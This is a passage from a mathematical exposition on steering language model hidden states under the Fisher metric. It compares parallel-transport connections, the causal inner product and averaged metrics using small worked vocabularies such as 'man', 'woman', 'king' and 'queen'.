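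Steering with a fixed vector can also change a word's probability along the way, even when that probability is the same at both ends. Starting at (−4, −2), where "man" is by far the likeliest word, repeated steps along (1, 0.5) lead to (4, 2), where "woman" is by far the likeliest. The probability of "king", which the steering was not supposed to change, is 0.117 at both ends. Halfway, at (0, 0), "man" and "woman" are equally likely, but the probability of "king" has nearly tripled to 0.333. It rises as long as the vector's slope of 0.5 exceeds σ(a), and falls afterwards.

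### Concept-factorizable predictions

To say what steering should leave alone, Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words without a counterpart, such as "friend". A prediction is concept-factorizable if one can describe it in two independent parts:

- a concept distribution P^W, which gives the probabilities of the concept's two values, 0 and 1;
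- an off-target distribution P^Z, which divides the total probability among the pairs and the neutral words, treating each pair as a single item.

The word with value w in pair i must have probability P^W(w)·P^Z(i), and a neutral word must have the probability that P^Z assigns to it. The odds between the two words in a pair must therefore be the same for every pair, so if "woman" is three times as likely as "man", "queen" must be three times as likely as "king". Ideal steering would change P^W and leave P^Z unchanged.

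The four-word vocabulary has two gender pairs, both with odds of e^a, so all its predictions are concept-factorizable. In the three-word vocabulary, "man" and "woman" form the only pair, and "king" counts as neutral because its counterpart is missing. With a single pair there are no other odds to match, so every prediction is concept-factorizable here too. The least disturbing direction still changes. Park and colleagues use concept-factorizability to prove that dual steering is optimal, but it does not guarantee that a fixed vector is optimal.

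When both predictions are concept-factorizable, the KL divergence between them splits into an on-target and an off-target part. The on-target part is the divergence between the two concept distributions, multiplied by the total probability of the pairs before steering. In the three-word example, that probability is 2/3. The concept distribution goes from 50:50 to 12:88, a divergence of 0.434 nats, so the on-target part is 2/3 × 0.434 = 0.289 nats for both routes. The off-target part is zero for the curved path and 0.185 nats for the fixed vector, or 39% of the fixed vector's total.

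This comparison depends on what one wants to preserve. In the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues instead require a steering vector to leave certain odds unchanged, and by that standard the fixed vector looks better. It keeps "king" as likely as "man", while the curved path makes "king" 4.2 times as likely as "man". But the fixed vector makes "woman" 7.4 times as likely as "king", though the two were equally likely before. Any step that changes the odds between "man" and "woman" must change the odds of "king" against at least one of them. The 2023 theorem does not resolve this conflict because it applies only to causally separable concepts, meaning that every combination of their values exists as an output, and gender and royalty no longer meet that condition once "queen" is removed from the vocabulary.

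Wang and colleagues instead measure off-target change by rescaling the probabilities of the words outside the concept pairs to sum to one, then computing the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions before and after steering. In the three-word vocabulary, "king" is the only such word, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and the measure is zero for both routes. The measure detects shifts in probability among words outside the pairs, but not a loss that reduces all their probabilities by the same proportion, which is the only off-target change in this example.

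### When one vector works at every hidden state

A fixed steering vector v has the same direction as G(λ)⁻¹β at every hidden state only if

G(λ)v = c(λ)β for every λ

where the number c(λ) may vary but the direction of the right-hand side may not. In the four-word vocabulary v = (1, 0) meets this condition for the gender probe, with c(λ) = σ(a)(1 − σ(a)). In the three-word vocabulary, G(λ) maps (1, 0) to p_w·(1 − p_w, −p_k), which is never a multiple of β.

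The condition puts strong demands on a vocabulary, as one can see in four steps:

1. Let u be any displacement that the probe ignores, so β·u = 0. Then uᵀG(λ)v = c(λ)β·u = 0, and v is orthogonal to u at every hidden state.
2. Since G(λ) is the matrix of second derivatives of A, this means that A is separable. It is one function of the distance moved along v plus another function of the movement along the displacements that the probe ignores.
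3. The sum of the exponentials of the logits is then a product, like (1 + e^a)(1 + e^b). For this to hold at every λ, the logit changes v·γ_y and u·γ_y must be independent when one draws the word y at random from the vocabulary.
4. Two words that agree on u·γ_y for every such u can differ only by a multiple of β. If no two words share a vector, independence therefore requires the vocabulary to consist of families of words lined up along β, all with the same number of members and the same spacing. In addition, v must have the same inner product with the first word of every family.

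"Man" and "woman" form one such family and "king" and "queen" the other. Without "queen", "king" has no partner. Two families of two words need at least four words, so no fixed vector is the least disturbing one everywhere in the three-word vocabulary, whichever probe one picks. Park and colleagues make a related assumption when they derive their constant inner product, that causally separable concepts are independent in a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

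No natural vocabulary satisfies the condition exactly for gender, since "the" and "friend" have no male or female counterpart. How much this matters in practice depends on how much probability such words have. Adding (2, 0) at (0, −4), where "king" starts at 0.009, incurs a penalty of 0.436 nats, compared with 0.430 for the curved path. Park and colleagues give the same reason why ordinary steering sometimes works. When nearly all the probability is on paired words and the direction is suitable, a fixed vector moves probability mainly from one member of a pair to the other, and little reaches neutral words.

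## Carrying a direction from one context to another

In the three-word vocabulary, the least disturbing step for the gender probe has different entries at different hidden states. These steps could still count as one direction under a rule for comparing displacements that treats them as equal. Mathematicians call such a rule a connection, and applying it bit by bit along a path is parallel transport. Several connections go naturally with the Fisher metric, including one under which every fixed steering vector is constant and another under which the least disturbing direction for a fixed probe is constant, even though its entries change.

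### What parallel transport does

Suppose a traveller stands on the equator at longitude 0° with an arrow pointing north. She walks to the North Pole without turning the arrow relative to the ground, then down to the equator along the meridian at 90° east, and back along the equator to her starting point. The arrow now points east, having turned 90° because of the Earth's curvature. On a flat plain, it would have come back pointing the way it started.

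In coordinates, a connection is a formula for how the entries of a displacement v must change when the point moves by a small step δ, and the change is linear in both δ and v. Applying these changes step by step along a path gives the transported vector. Two paths with the same endpoints generally give different results. A path is straight according to the connection (a geodesic) if its direction of travel, when transported along the path, keeps pointing along the path.

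A connection is flat if its curvature is zero everywhere. *Minimization of Functions on Dually Flat Spaces Using Geodesic Descent* (2025) uses the working definition that all the corrections vanish in some coordinate system. In those coordinates a transported vector keeps its entries, so the result doesn't depend on the route. The one exception is a space with a hole, where routes on either side of the hole can give different results, as *Variational Learning with Lie Group Exponential Families* (2026) illustrates with the handle of a coffee mug. This exception doesn't apply to the space of hidden states λ, which has no holes.

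### Three rules at the softmax

The e-connection (e for "exponential") carries a displacement v from λ₀ to any other λ without changing its entries. Researchers do this when they add the same steering vector in every context.

The m-connection (m for "mixture") keeps the entries constant in the dual coordinates φ. A small step v at λ₀ changes φ by G(λ₀)v. To change φ by the same amount at λ, the step must be

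G(λ)⁻¹G(λ₀)v

The Levi-Civita connection is the only torsion-free connection that preserves lengths and angles under the Fisher metric. Nielsen states the theorem that every metric has exactly one such connection. A connection is torsion-free if small parallelograms close, meaning that stepping along u and then along the transported v reaches the same point as stepping along v and then along the transported u, up to a negligible error.

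The formula for the Levi-Civita connection involves the third cumulant of the unembedding vectors, a measure of how skewed they are under the current prediction:

T(δ, v) = E[ ((γ − φ)·δ) ((γ − φ)·v) (γ − φ) | λ ]

Just as G holds the second derivatives of A, T holds the third, so T(δ, v) is the amount by which Gv changes when λ moves by δ and v stays fixed. The three rules correct v for this change to different degrees:

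- the e-connection makes no correction;
- the Levi-Civita connection adds −½ G⁻¹T(δ, v);
- the m-connection adds −G⁻¹T(δ, v), which keeps Gv constant.

The factor of one half keeps the length of v constant. When λ moves by δ, the change in G raises the squared length vᵀGv by vᵀT(δ, v), and the correction to v lowers it by the same amount, 2 × ½ vᵀT(δ, v). Nielsen derives the half differently, by showing that the Levi-Civita connection is the average of the e- and m-connections. Other weighted averages of the two form a continuous family of connections.

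The three-word vocabulary of "man", "woman" and "king" shows how much the rules differ. Each rule carries the gender vector (1, 0) along a straight line from the hidden state (0, 0), where all three words are equally likely, to (0, 2), where "king" has a probability of 0.787 and the other two have 0.107 each. The last three columns give the change in each word's probability per unit of a very small step along the vector.

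| | Vector | Fisher length | man | woman | king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.471 | −0.111 | +0.222 | −0.111 |
| At (0, 2), by the e-connection | (1, 0) | 0.308 | −0.011 | +0.095 | −0.084 |
| At (0, 2), by Levi-Civita | (1.77, 0.31) | 0.471 | −0.046 | +0.142 | −0.097 |
| At (0, 2), by the m-connection | (3.13, 0.90) | 0.772 | −0.111 | +0.222 | −0.111 |

The e-connection preserves the effect on log-odds, so a small step still raises the log-odds of "woman" against "man" without changing those of "king" against "man". The m-connection preserves the effect on probabilities, although this takes a much larger step because "woman" is unlikely in the new context. Levi-Civita transport preserves the overall size of the disturbance but not how it is divided among the words, so it preserves neither the effect on log-odds nor the effect on probabilities.

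### Fixed vectors and fixed probes are both constant

The e- and m-connections are both flat, because each has coordinates in which a vector keeps the same entries as it is carried from point to point (λ for the e-connection and φ for the m-connection). For the m-connection, this also follows from the formula. Carrying v from λ₀ to λ₂ through λ₁ multiplies it by G(λ₂)⁻¹G(λ₁)G(λ₁)⁻¹G(λ₀). The λ₁ factors cancel, so the result is the same as carrying v directly from λ₀ to λ₂.

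Neither connection preserves the inner product of two vectors that it carries itself. But if the e-connection carries u and the m-connection carries v, their inner product at the new hidden state is

uᵀG(λ) · G(λ)⁻¹G(λ₀)v = uᵀG(λ₀)v

which is what it was at the start. Nielsen proves this for all dually flat spaces and notes that Norden and Sen each studied such paired transports in the 1930s and 1940s.

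For language models, the useful case is v = G(λ₀)⁻¹β, the displacement that the metric assigns to a probe β at λ₀. The m-connection carries v to G(λ)⁻¹G(λ₀)G(λ₀)⁻¹β = G(λ)⁻¹β, which is the displacement that the metric assigns to the same probe at λ. The least disturbing directions for one probe are therefore the same direction under the m-connection, even when their entries differ. A fixed steering vector u is constant under the e-connection. Carrying u by the e-connection and v by the m-connection preserves their inner product, β·u, which is the amount by which u raises the probe's reading. Computing β·u requires no metric.

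This explains how a global probe can coexist with a changing metric, but the probe's least disturbing direction can still change with context. The two rules give the same direction in every context only if the vocabulary meets the strict condition worked out for the small examples. The step size needed for a given rise in the probe's reading also varies between contexts.

### Curvature in the two small vocabularies

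The average of two flat connections need not be flat, and in the three-word vocabulary the Levi-Civita connection is curved. To see this, give each prediction the coordinates

x₁ = 2√p(man), x₂ = 2√p(woman), x₃ = 2√p(king)

The probabilities sum to one, so the squares of these coordinates sum to four. The coordinates are all positive, so the predictions fill one octant of a sphere of radius 2. The Fisher length of a small step is its ordinary length on this sphere, because δᵀGδ equals the sum over words of (change in p)²/p, which is the sum of the squared changes in x.

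The corners of the octant are the three predictions that give one word all the probability. The sides meet at right angles, as they do in the traveller's triangle on the Earth, so Levi-Civita transport around this triangle also turns a vector by 90°. In general, the angle is the enclosed area times the curvature. Here the area is 2π and the curvature of a sphere of radius 2 is 1/4, so the angle is π/2. No finite hidden state reaches a corner, so the angle only approaches 90° as the triangle grows towards the full octant.

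More moderate predictions still produce a noticeable turn. For example, three contexts might each give a different word a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. Carrying a vector around the triangle of shortest paths between these contexts turns it by about 19°. A direction carried straight from the first context to the second would therefore end up about 19° away from the same direction carried by way of the third.

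Adding "queen" removes the curvature because the metric for the four-word vocabulary is diagonal and each entry depends only on its own coordinate. Replacing a by 2 arcsin√σ(a), and b likewise, rescales each axis so that the metric becomes the identity matrix everywhere. The model's possible predictions form a flat square with sides of length π. Levi-Civita transport is therefore independent of the path, although G varies from point to point.

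A metric that depends on position can thus still be flat. Nielsen's example is a flat plane in polar coordinates, where the connection has nonzero coefficients. Even when the metric is flat, parallel transport can change a vector's components. In the four-word vocabulary, transport from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the gender vector (1, 0) to (1.54, 0) under the Levi-Civita connection and to (2.38, 0) under the m-connection, so its direction in λ stays the same. But the same Levi-Civita transport changes (1, 1) to (1.54, 1), which points in a different direction in λ.

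The curvature also depends on which predictions a model can produce, so it cannot be inferred from the curvature of the set of all predictions. All possible predictions over four words form part of a three-dimensional sphere, but a hidden state with two entries reaches only the flat square inside it. Mabrok gives a lower limit for the Fisher distance between two predictions in a language model: twice the arccosine of the sum over tokens of √(p₀p₁). This is the shortest distance on the sphere, and the distance within a model equals it only if the model's shortest path is also a shortest path on the sphere. Between certainty of "man" and certainty of "queen", the limit is π ≈ 3.14, but the shortest path within the square is its diagonal, which has length √2·π ≈ 4.44.

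### Straight lines between two contexts

The choice of connection also determines what counts as moving straight from one prediction to another. The e-connection's geodesics are straight lines in λ, so they are the paths that adding a fixed vector traces out. The m-connection's are straight lines in φ, the paths of dual steering. Park and colleagues call movement along the two kinds of line primal and dual interpolation, and prove that each solves a minimisation problem. At a fraction t of the way from a prediction P₀ to a prediction P₁,

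- the primal interpolation minimises (1 − t) KL(P ‖ P₀) + t KL(P ‖ P₁);
- the dual interpolation minimises (1 − t) KL(P₀ ‖ P) + t KL(P₁ ‖ P).

In both cases, P ranges over the predictions the model can produce. In the primal case, let λ_t be the point on the straight line in λ. The sum at any other λ exceeds the sum at λ_t by exactly KL(p_λ ‖ p_λt), which cannot be negative, so the sum is smallest at λ_t. In the dual case, let φ_t be the point on the straight line in φ. The gradient of the sum with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ_t. The sum is convex, so it is smallest where this gradient is zero, which is where φ(λ) = φ_t.

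The KL divergence penalises different mistakes depending on the order of its arguments. KL(P ‖ P₀) becomes very large if P gives substantial probability to a word that is nearly impossible under P₀. Primal interpolation therefore favours words that both contexts allow, and Park and colleagues compare it to a logical AND. KL(P₀ ‖ P) becomes very large if a word that is likely under P₀ is nearly impossible under P. Dual interpolation therefore keeps words that are likely in either context, like a logical OR.

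Suppose one context in the three-word vocabulary predicts "woman" with probability 0.80, "man" with 0.19 and "king" with 0.01, and the other swaps the probabilities of "woman" and "king". At the primal midpoint, the probability of the shared word "man" rises to 0.52, while "woman" and "king" have 0.24 each. At the dual midpoint, "man" stays at 0.19, while "woman" and "king" have 0.405 each.

Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with the "Paris" and "Berlin" contexts in a language model and with a version of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. CLIP applies a softmax to candidate images much as a language model does to tokens. The primal midpoint between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" made an image of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did. Dual interpolation instead spread the probability over the images that fit one caption or the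 other. Each illustration uses only a single pair of inputs, but both follow the pattern expected from the minimisation result.

The comparison with OR is limited, however, because the model cannot produce every mixture of two predictions. In the four-word vocabulary, suppose one context is at (−4, −4), where "man" has a probability of 0.96, and the other is at (4, 4), where "queen" has the same probability. The primal and dual midpoints are both (0, 0), where each word has a probability of 0.25. "Woman" and "king" were very unlikely in both contexts, so this midpoint resembles neither an AND nor an OR. A language model has far more tokens than entries in its hidden state, so it too can produce only some mixtures.

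### What would justify one rule over another

The metric alone does not determine which connection to use. Levi-Civita is the only connection that preserves lengths and angles and has no torsion. But a researcher who calls two displacements "the same direction for gender" usually means that they change the same words in the same way, and preserving a displacement's length does not guarantee that.

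If "the same way" means the same change in log-odds, the e-connection is the right choice, because a fixed displacement changes the log-odds by the same amount after every text. The e-connection also doesn't require inverting G, so it works even where the prediction is nearly certain.

The m-connection is appropriate for keeping a probe fixed while disturbing the prediction as little as possible, but it can produce very large vectors when the model is confident. In the three-word vocabulary, the gender vector (1, 0) from (0, 0) becomes roughly (135, 45) at (0, 6), where "king" has a probability of 0.995. The rule matches only the initial rates of change in the probabilities, so a small enough multiple of this vector has the intended effect, while adding the whole vector would make "woman" almost certain. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to G before inverting it limits the vector's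 size, but then the inner product with e-transported vectors is no longer exactly constant.

Park and colleagues choose the e- and m-connections because these fit linear probes and steering. They contrast this with work by Arvanitidis and others, who used shortest paths under the Levi-Civita connection to study generative models. The Levi-Civita connection is the better choice if the aim is to compare total disturbance between contexts. One can also preserve lengths without path-dependence by dropping the requirement of no torsion, a possibility that Nielsen mentions. For example, the rule

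v → G(λ)^(−1/2) G(λ₀)^(1/2) v

preserves all lengths and angles, and only the two endpoints matter. But the symmetric square root of a matrix depends on the coordinates, so two descriptions of the same model could give different transported vectors. This rule replaces the choice of a path with an arbitrary choice of axes at each point.

### Which path joins two texts

Changing "He is my" to "She is my" replaces one token, and no text lies halfway between, so a language model's hidden state jumps from one point to another. This doesn't matter for the e- and m-connections, because their formulas use only the endpoints. Levi-Civita transport requires a path, which could be the shortest path under the Fisher metric, a straight line in λ, a straight line in φ, or a chain of hidden states from texts that change one word at a time. If the connection is curved, the result can depend on which path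 is used.

Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, objects to any transport between the hidden states of successive tokens because the path would pass through states that the model never produced. This objection is not decisive at the softmax, because the formula gives a prediction for every λ and the Fisher metric therefore exists along the whole path. But the transported vector then depends on how the softmax behaves at states that may never occur, and it is unclear why those states should determine whether a concept has the same direction in two real texts.

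At an intermediate layer, the same hidden state h can have a different Jacobian J in two contexts, because the layers that follow also take in information from earlier positions in the text. The pullback metric is then not a function of h alone, and Levi-Civita transport between the contexts is undefined until one specifies how the rest of the text changes along the path. A rule based only on the endpoints needs no path. If J₀ and J₁ are the Jacobians in the two contexts and J₁ is invertible, the displacement J₁⁻¹J₀v causes the same small change in λ in the second context as v does in the first. Its entries generally differ from those of v, so copying a steering vector at an intermediate layer is not the same as applying the e-connection at the softmax.

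### Transport in real language models

Modenbach applied a different connection from the three above to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small. It rotates hidden states from an earlier layer, using the final hidden state and the embedding vectors of the two most likely next tokens. Its strength is proportional to the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it approaches zero as the top token's probability approaches 1. As a rotation, it preserves Euclidean lengths rather than Fisher lengths.

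Modenbach avoided paths between contexts by carrying vectors around very small loops at single points in written analyses of chess positions. In Qwen, the resulting changes clustered by region of the chessboard, and a random rotation of matching size did not reproduce this clustering. The structure was weaker in Mistral. These results are evidence that the rotations reflect something about the model's representation of the board. However, each loop begins and ends at the same final hidden state, so the experiment does not compare a concept's direction in one context with its direction in another.

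Other work is related mainly by vocabulary or method. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), "relational transport" means predicting a displacement in one model from displacements in another. In *Variational Learning with Lie Group Exponential Families*, the transported vectors are past gradients. An optimiser has to bring them to the current point before averaging them, and the average has three versions, depending on the connection used.

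No one appears to have published an experiment that carries a concept direction between two contexts of a language model by the m- or Levi-Civita connection and then tests its effect. Only copying the vector unchanged has been tested this way, and directions fitted to one context often transfer poorly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), they kept only 10–40% of their alignment with the concept in other contexts. A direct comparison would use each rule to carry a direction that works in one context to a second, then measure the intended and off-target changes there. Without such a comparison, the case for any rule other than copying is purely mathematical.

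## Replacing the changing metric by one constant inner product

Transport rules keep the changing metric and adjust vectors to it. The alternative is to use one inner product after every text, so that two concept vectors have a single cosine and each probe has a single steering vector. The two main candidates are the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which depends only on the unembedding vectors, and the averaged metric, which is the mean of the Fisher metric over a chosen set of contexts. Unlike the Euclidean inner product, both assign a probe the same steering vector whichever linear coordinates one uses.

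### The causal inner product

Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of the two. English versus French and English versus Russian are not causally separable, because these two contrasts cannot vary independently.

Park and colleagues start from pairs of words that differ in one concept W. If γ_queen − γ_king, γ_woman − γ_man and the other differences are all positive multiples of one vector γ̄_W, that vector represents W among the unembedding vectors. It also works as a probe, because γ̄_W·λ is proportional to the log-odds within each pair. An inner product with matrix M is causal if

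γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0

for all causally separable concepts W and Z.

This condition is meant to turn probes into steering vectors. A steering vector u for W should raise the log-odds within W's pairs and leave the log-odds within Z's pairs unchanged, so it must satisfy u·γ̄_W > 0 and u·γ̄_Z = 0. Mγ̄_W satisfies both, and its direction is the only one that does if W has d − 1 causally separable partners whose vectors form a basis together with γ̄_W.

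These requirements contain no metric and do not depend on the context. In principle one could solve them directly, but in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 that would take 4,095 partner concepts for each W. Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary: learning that such a word is French says little about whether it is male or female. More exactly, if u and v are the steering vectors of two causally separable concepts, u·γ and v·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The matrix M then follows in three steps:

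1. Let the columns of B be d mutually separable concept vectors, scaled to length one under M. Orthogonality means that BᵀMB = I, so M⁻¹ = BBᵀ.
2. The steering vectors are the columns of MB. Since they give uncorrelated readings, (MB)ᵀ Cov(γ) (MB) is a diagonal matrix, which Park and colleagues write as D⁻¹.
3. Because MB is the inverse transpose of B, Cov(γ) = BD⁻¹Bᵀ. Setting D = I gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

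Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D and use the identity for convenience. The choice doesn't change the steering direction for a concept in the basis, because Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W points the same way as Mγ̄_W for every D. But D sets the relative lengths of the concept vectors, so it affects the cosine between vectors that mix several concepts, and the assumptions don't determine that cosine.

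### What near-orthogonality is worth as evidence

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as verb to past tense. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned more closely with the direction computed from that concept's other pairs than differences between random words did. Under Cov(γ)⁻¹, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the larger overlaps were mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms.

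Unexpectedly, most causally separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. The causal inner product still did better in some cases, for example by removing large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings, but the Euclidean one did not.

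In the LessWrong essay *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, critics questioned how much this orthogonality shows. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), called whitening, turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted relations would hold even for invented categories. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in n dimensions have cosines of only about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. The critics reran a follow-up study by Park and others on categories and hierarchies, and found the same near-orthogonality for nonsense categories and for random, untrained unembedding vectors. Vectors for "joy" and "sadness" were also nearly orthogonal, although the critics expected opposites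 to point in opposite directions.

The result for "joy" and "sadness" is less damaging to the 2023 method, which would use a single vector from sad words to happy ones. Reversing that vector flips its sign under any inner product. The results for nonsense and untrained vectors are more serious, because they mean that one should expect a cosine near zero by default, so the informative pairs are those that are not orthogonal.

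Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept this point in *When Language Representations Interact* and examine the exceptions. They computed directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most directions without a language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the deviations followed known similarities between languages. Some overlap follows from arithmetic. If the eight languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, English→French and English→German would still have a cosine of 0.5 because both start from English. But arithmetic does not explain overlap between directions that share no language, such as one involving Italian and Portuguese and another involving Spanish, and random vectors would not produce overlap that matches how languages are related. The causal inner product therefore seems to preserve some real structure, though much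 less than a chart full of near-zero cosines suggests.

Park and colleagues separately tested steering. They had ChatGPT-4 generate contexts that "king" could follow, such as "Long live the", and kept only those for which "king" was LLaMA-2's top prediction. They then added multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W for gender to the hidden states of 15 such contexts. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", however, the largest multiple made "woman" the most likely next word, and "monarch", which has no gender and had been second, dropped out of the top five. The method is designed only to preserve the odds within pairs that differ in a separable concept, and "monarch" and "woman" are not such a pair. Park and colleagues criticise their earlier approach for this reason in their 2026 paper. Marinov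 and colleagues likewise found consistent changes in log-odds but only limited control over the models' generated text.

The causal inner product is still used. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses it to place hidden states and unembedding vectors in one space.

### The Fisher metric of a completely undecided model

As defined, the causal inner product measures differences between unembedding vectors, which are probes from the point of view of the hidden state. To measure a displacement u, write it as u = Mγ̄ and give it the length of γ̄. Its squared length is then

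γ̄ᵀMγ̄ = uᵀM⁻¹u = uᵀCov(γ)u

At λ = 0 every logit is zero, so every token has the same probability. The Fisher metric at that point is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with equal weights:

G(0) = Cov(γ)

The causal inner product (with D = I) is therefore the Fisher metric at one hidden state, applied at all the others. The steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W is the least disturbing small step for the probe γ̄_W when the model assigns every token the same probability. In the three-word vocabulary of "man", "woman" and "king", this constant inner product would fix the slope of the gender step at 0.5, although the best slope varies between 0 and 1.

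No real context makes LLaMA-2 give each of its 32,000 tokens the same probability of 0.003%, and a normalisation step before the softmax keeps its hidden states away from zero. In a real context, a few tokens have most of the probability, so G(λ) depends almost entirely on how their vectors differ. Cov(γ) instead weights all tokens equally, so a token that the model almost never predicts counts as much as "the".

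Park and colleagues weight all tokens equally, regardless of how often they occur, to keep habits of usage out of the relation between concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, language and gender would be correlated in real predictions even though the two can vary independently. But a vocabulary is not a neutral sample of concepts, because it reflects the tokenizer's training data and contains many word fragments. Park and colleagues mention the French words "bas" and "est", which are also pieces of "basalt" and "estuary". Adding a thousand unused tokens to a vocabulary could change Cov(γ) considerably while leaving G(λ) almost the same in every real context. Uniform weighting makes sense for asking which concepts *can* vary independently, but it gives no reason to expect that Cov(γ) measures how much a step disturbs actual predictions.

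Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use the version for hidden states directly. They object that word pairs cannot capture a concept like truthfulness and that "king" and "queen" could equally stand for two neighbouring playing cards. They instead take differences between the hidden states of contrasting prompts, divide each by its length and add them up. One of the two lengths they try for a difference u is √(uᵀCov(γ)u). They also use it at intermediate layers, where the Fisher metric of a uniform prediction would be JᵀCov(γ)J, with J the Jacobian of the remaining layers. Leaving out J amounts to assuming that those layers pass displacements on unchanged.

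### Averaging the metric over real contexts

If the uniform prediction is unrepresentative, one can average the metric over contexts that the model does meet. Suppose someone has to add the same small displacement δ after every text x in some collection. The average KL divergence is

E_x[ KL(p_λx ‖ p_λx+δ) ] ≈ E_x[ ½ δᵀG(λ_x)δ ] = ½ δᵀḠδ, with Ḡ = E_x[G(λ_x)]

The last step works because δ is the same in every context. Among all displacements that raise a probe's reading by ε, the one with the smallest average disturbance is

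δ = ε Ḡ⁻¹β / (βᵀḠ⁻¹β)

This is the formula for a single context, with Ḡ in place of G(λ). It holds for small steps however much G varies, but when G varies strongly, the best shared vector may be much worse than a vector computed for each context. Picozzi uses this approach to build reusable updates from a metric averaged over reference prompts.

For larger steps, one can differentiate the exact KL divergence. The best shared displacement then satisfies

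E_x[φ(λ_x + δ)] = E_x[φ(λ_x)] + sβ

for some number s. In dual steering, the dual coordinates φ move along β in each context. Here only their average has to do so, and individual contexts can drift to either side.

Averaging the metric and averaging the steering vectors give different directions. For the hidden states (0, 0) and (2, 0) of the three-word vocabulary, Ḡ⁻¹β has a slope of 0.61, while the mean of the two vectors G(λ)⁻¹β has a slope of 0.74. Scaling both vectors to raise the probe's reading equally before averaging them gives a slope of 0.69. The unscaled mean is weighted towards the vector at (2, 0), where the model is more confident. Confidence makes G small, so G⁻¹β is long and counts for more in the mean, even though the choice of direction matters less there. For equal rises in the reading, the vector with slope 0.61 causes 4% more disturbance than recomputing the direction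 at each state, and the vector with slope 0.74 causes 6% more.

Averaging also reduces degeneracy. A change of gender has almost no length in a context where the model splits its probability only between "father" and "uncle", but it does have length where the split is between "father" and "mother". With enough varied contexts, Ḡ can be invertible even when every individual matrix is singular to numerical precision.

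### What the averaged metric leaves out

The law of total covariance shows how Ḡ relates to the unembedding vectors. Draw a context x at random, then a token from the model's prediction for it. The covariance of that token's vector splits into the average covariance within contexts, which is Ḡ, and the covariance of the within-context averages φ(λ_x). Rearranging gives

Ḡ = Cov_freq(γ) − Cov_x(φ(λ_x))

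where Cov_freq(γ) weights each token by its average predicted probability, roughly its frequency in the texts. Two things therefore separate the averaged metric from the causal inner product. Common tokens count for more, and whatever the context already settles drops out.

The subtraction can be large. Suppose half the contexts are English and half French, and the model gives the right language a probability of 0.99 in each. If a displacement raises the logits of all French words by one, the logit changes have a variance of 0.25 across all the texts. Of this, 0.2401 lies between contexts and 0.0099 within them, so Ḡ keeps only 4%. A steering vector for another concept could then contain a sizeable language component that adds little to its length under Ḡ. But raising the French logits by five in an English context causes a KL divergence of 0.86 nats, seven times what the second-order formula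 gives.

More generally, uncertain predictions dominate the average because G(λ) approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain. For a choice between two tokens, a 50:50 prediction contributes 25 times as much as a 99:1 prediction. This weighting is correct for small steps, which barely change confident predictions. Dividing each G(λ) by its overall size would give contexts equal influence, but the result would no longer measure average KL divergence.

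Ḡ also depends on which contexts are averaged. Averaging over news articles can lead to a different steering vector than averaging over computer code, and the result for a mixture depends on the proportions. The mathematics does not determine which collection is right. If a user knows where a steering vector will be used, the natural choice is to average over those contexts, but there is no natural choice for describing the geometry of the model as a whole.

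Angles under Ḡ may not match the angles in any context. In the four-word vocabulary that includes "queen", the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of −0.41 at (2, 0) and +0.41 at (0, 2), but they are orthogonal under the average of these two metrics. A cosine of zero under Ḡ can therefore mean that two concepts never interfere, or that they interfere in opposite ways in different contexts.

Averaging matrices from different hidden states assumes that equal entries mean equal displacements, which is the rule of the e-connection. Averaging in the dual coordinates φ gives a different answer. A small step in φ has squared length δφᵀG(λ)⁻¹δφ. Among shared steps in φ that produce a given average rise in the probe's reading, the one that disturbs predictions least is a multiple of β. In λ this step is a multiple of G(λ)⁻¹β, which differs between contexts, so the direction must again be recomputed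 for each context. An averaged metric cannot show that directions in λ are globally meaningful, because its construction assumes they are. The assumption is reasonable for steering, because a user who adds one stored vector everywhere uses the same entries each time.

### Averaging over a neighbourhood of sentences

One can also compute a separate average for each small group of related texts. Tanvir and Zhong (2026) do this in *Fisher-IRG* with two groups for each of 1,800 sentences, one of 10 paraphrases and one of 64 variants with a changed meaning. For example, "The city council approved the proposal to build a new public library downtown" has a variant in which the council rejected the proposal.

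Tanvir and Zhong average the pullback metric at a given layer over some of the paraphrases to get F_sp and over some of the changed sentences to get F_sc, and keep the other variants for testing. They note that averaging in the layer's common coordinates avoids parallel transport, since the aim is to compare how different states respond to one shared displacement. They then look for directions v that make

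vᵀF_sc v / vᵀ(F_sp + εI)v

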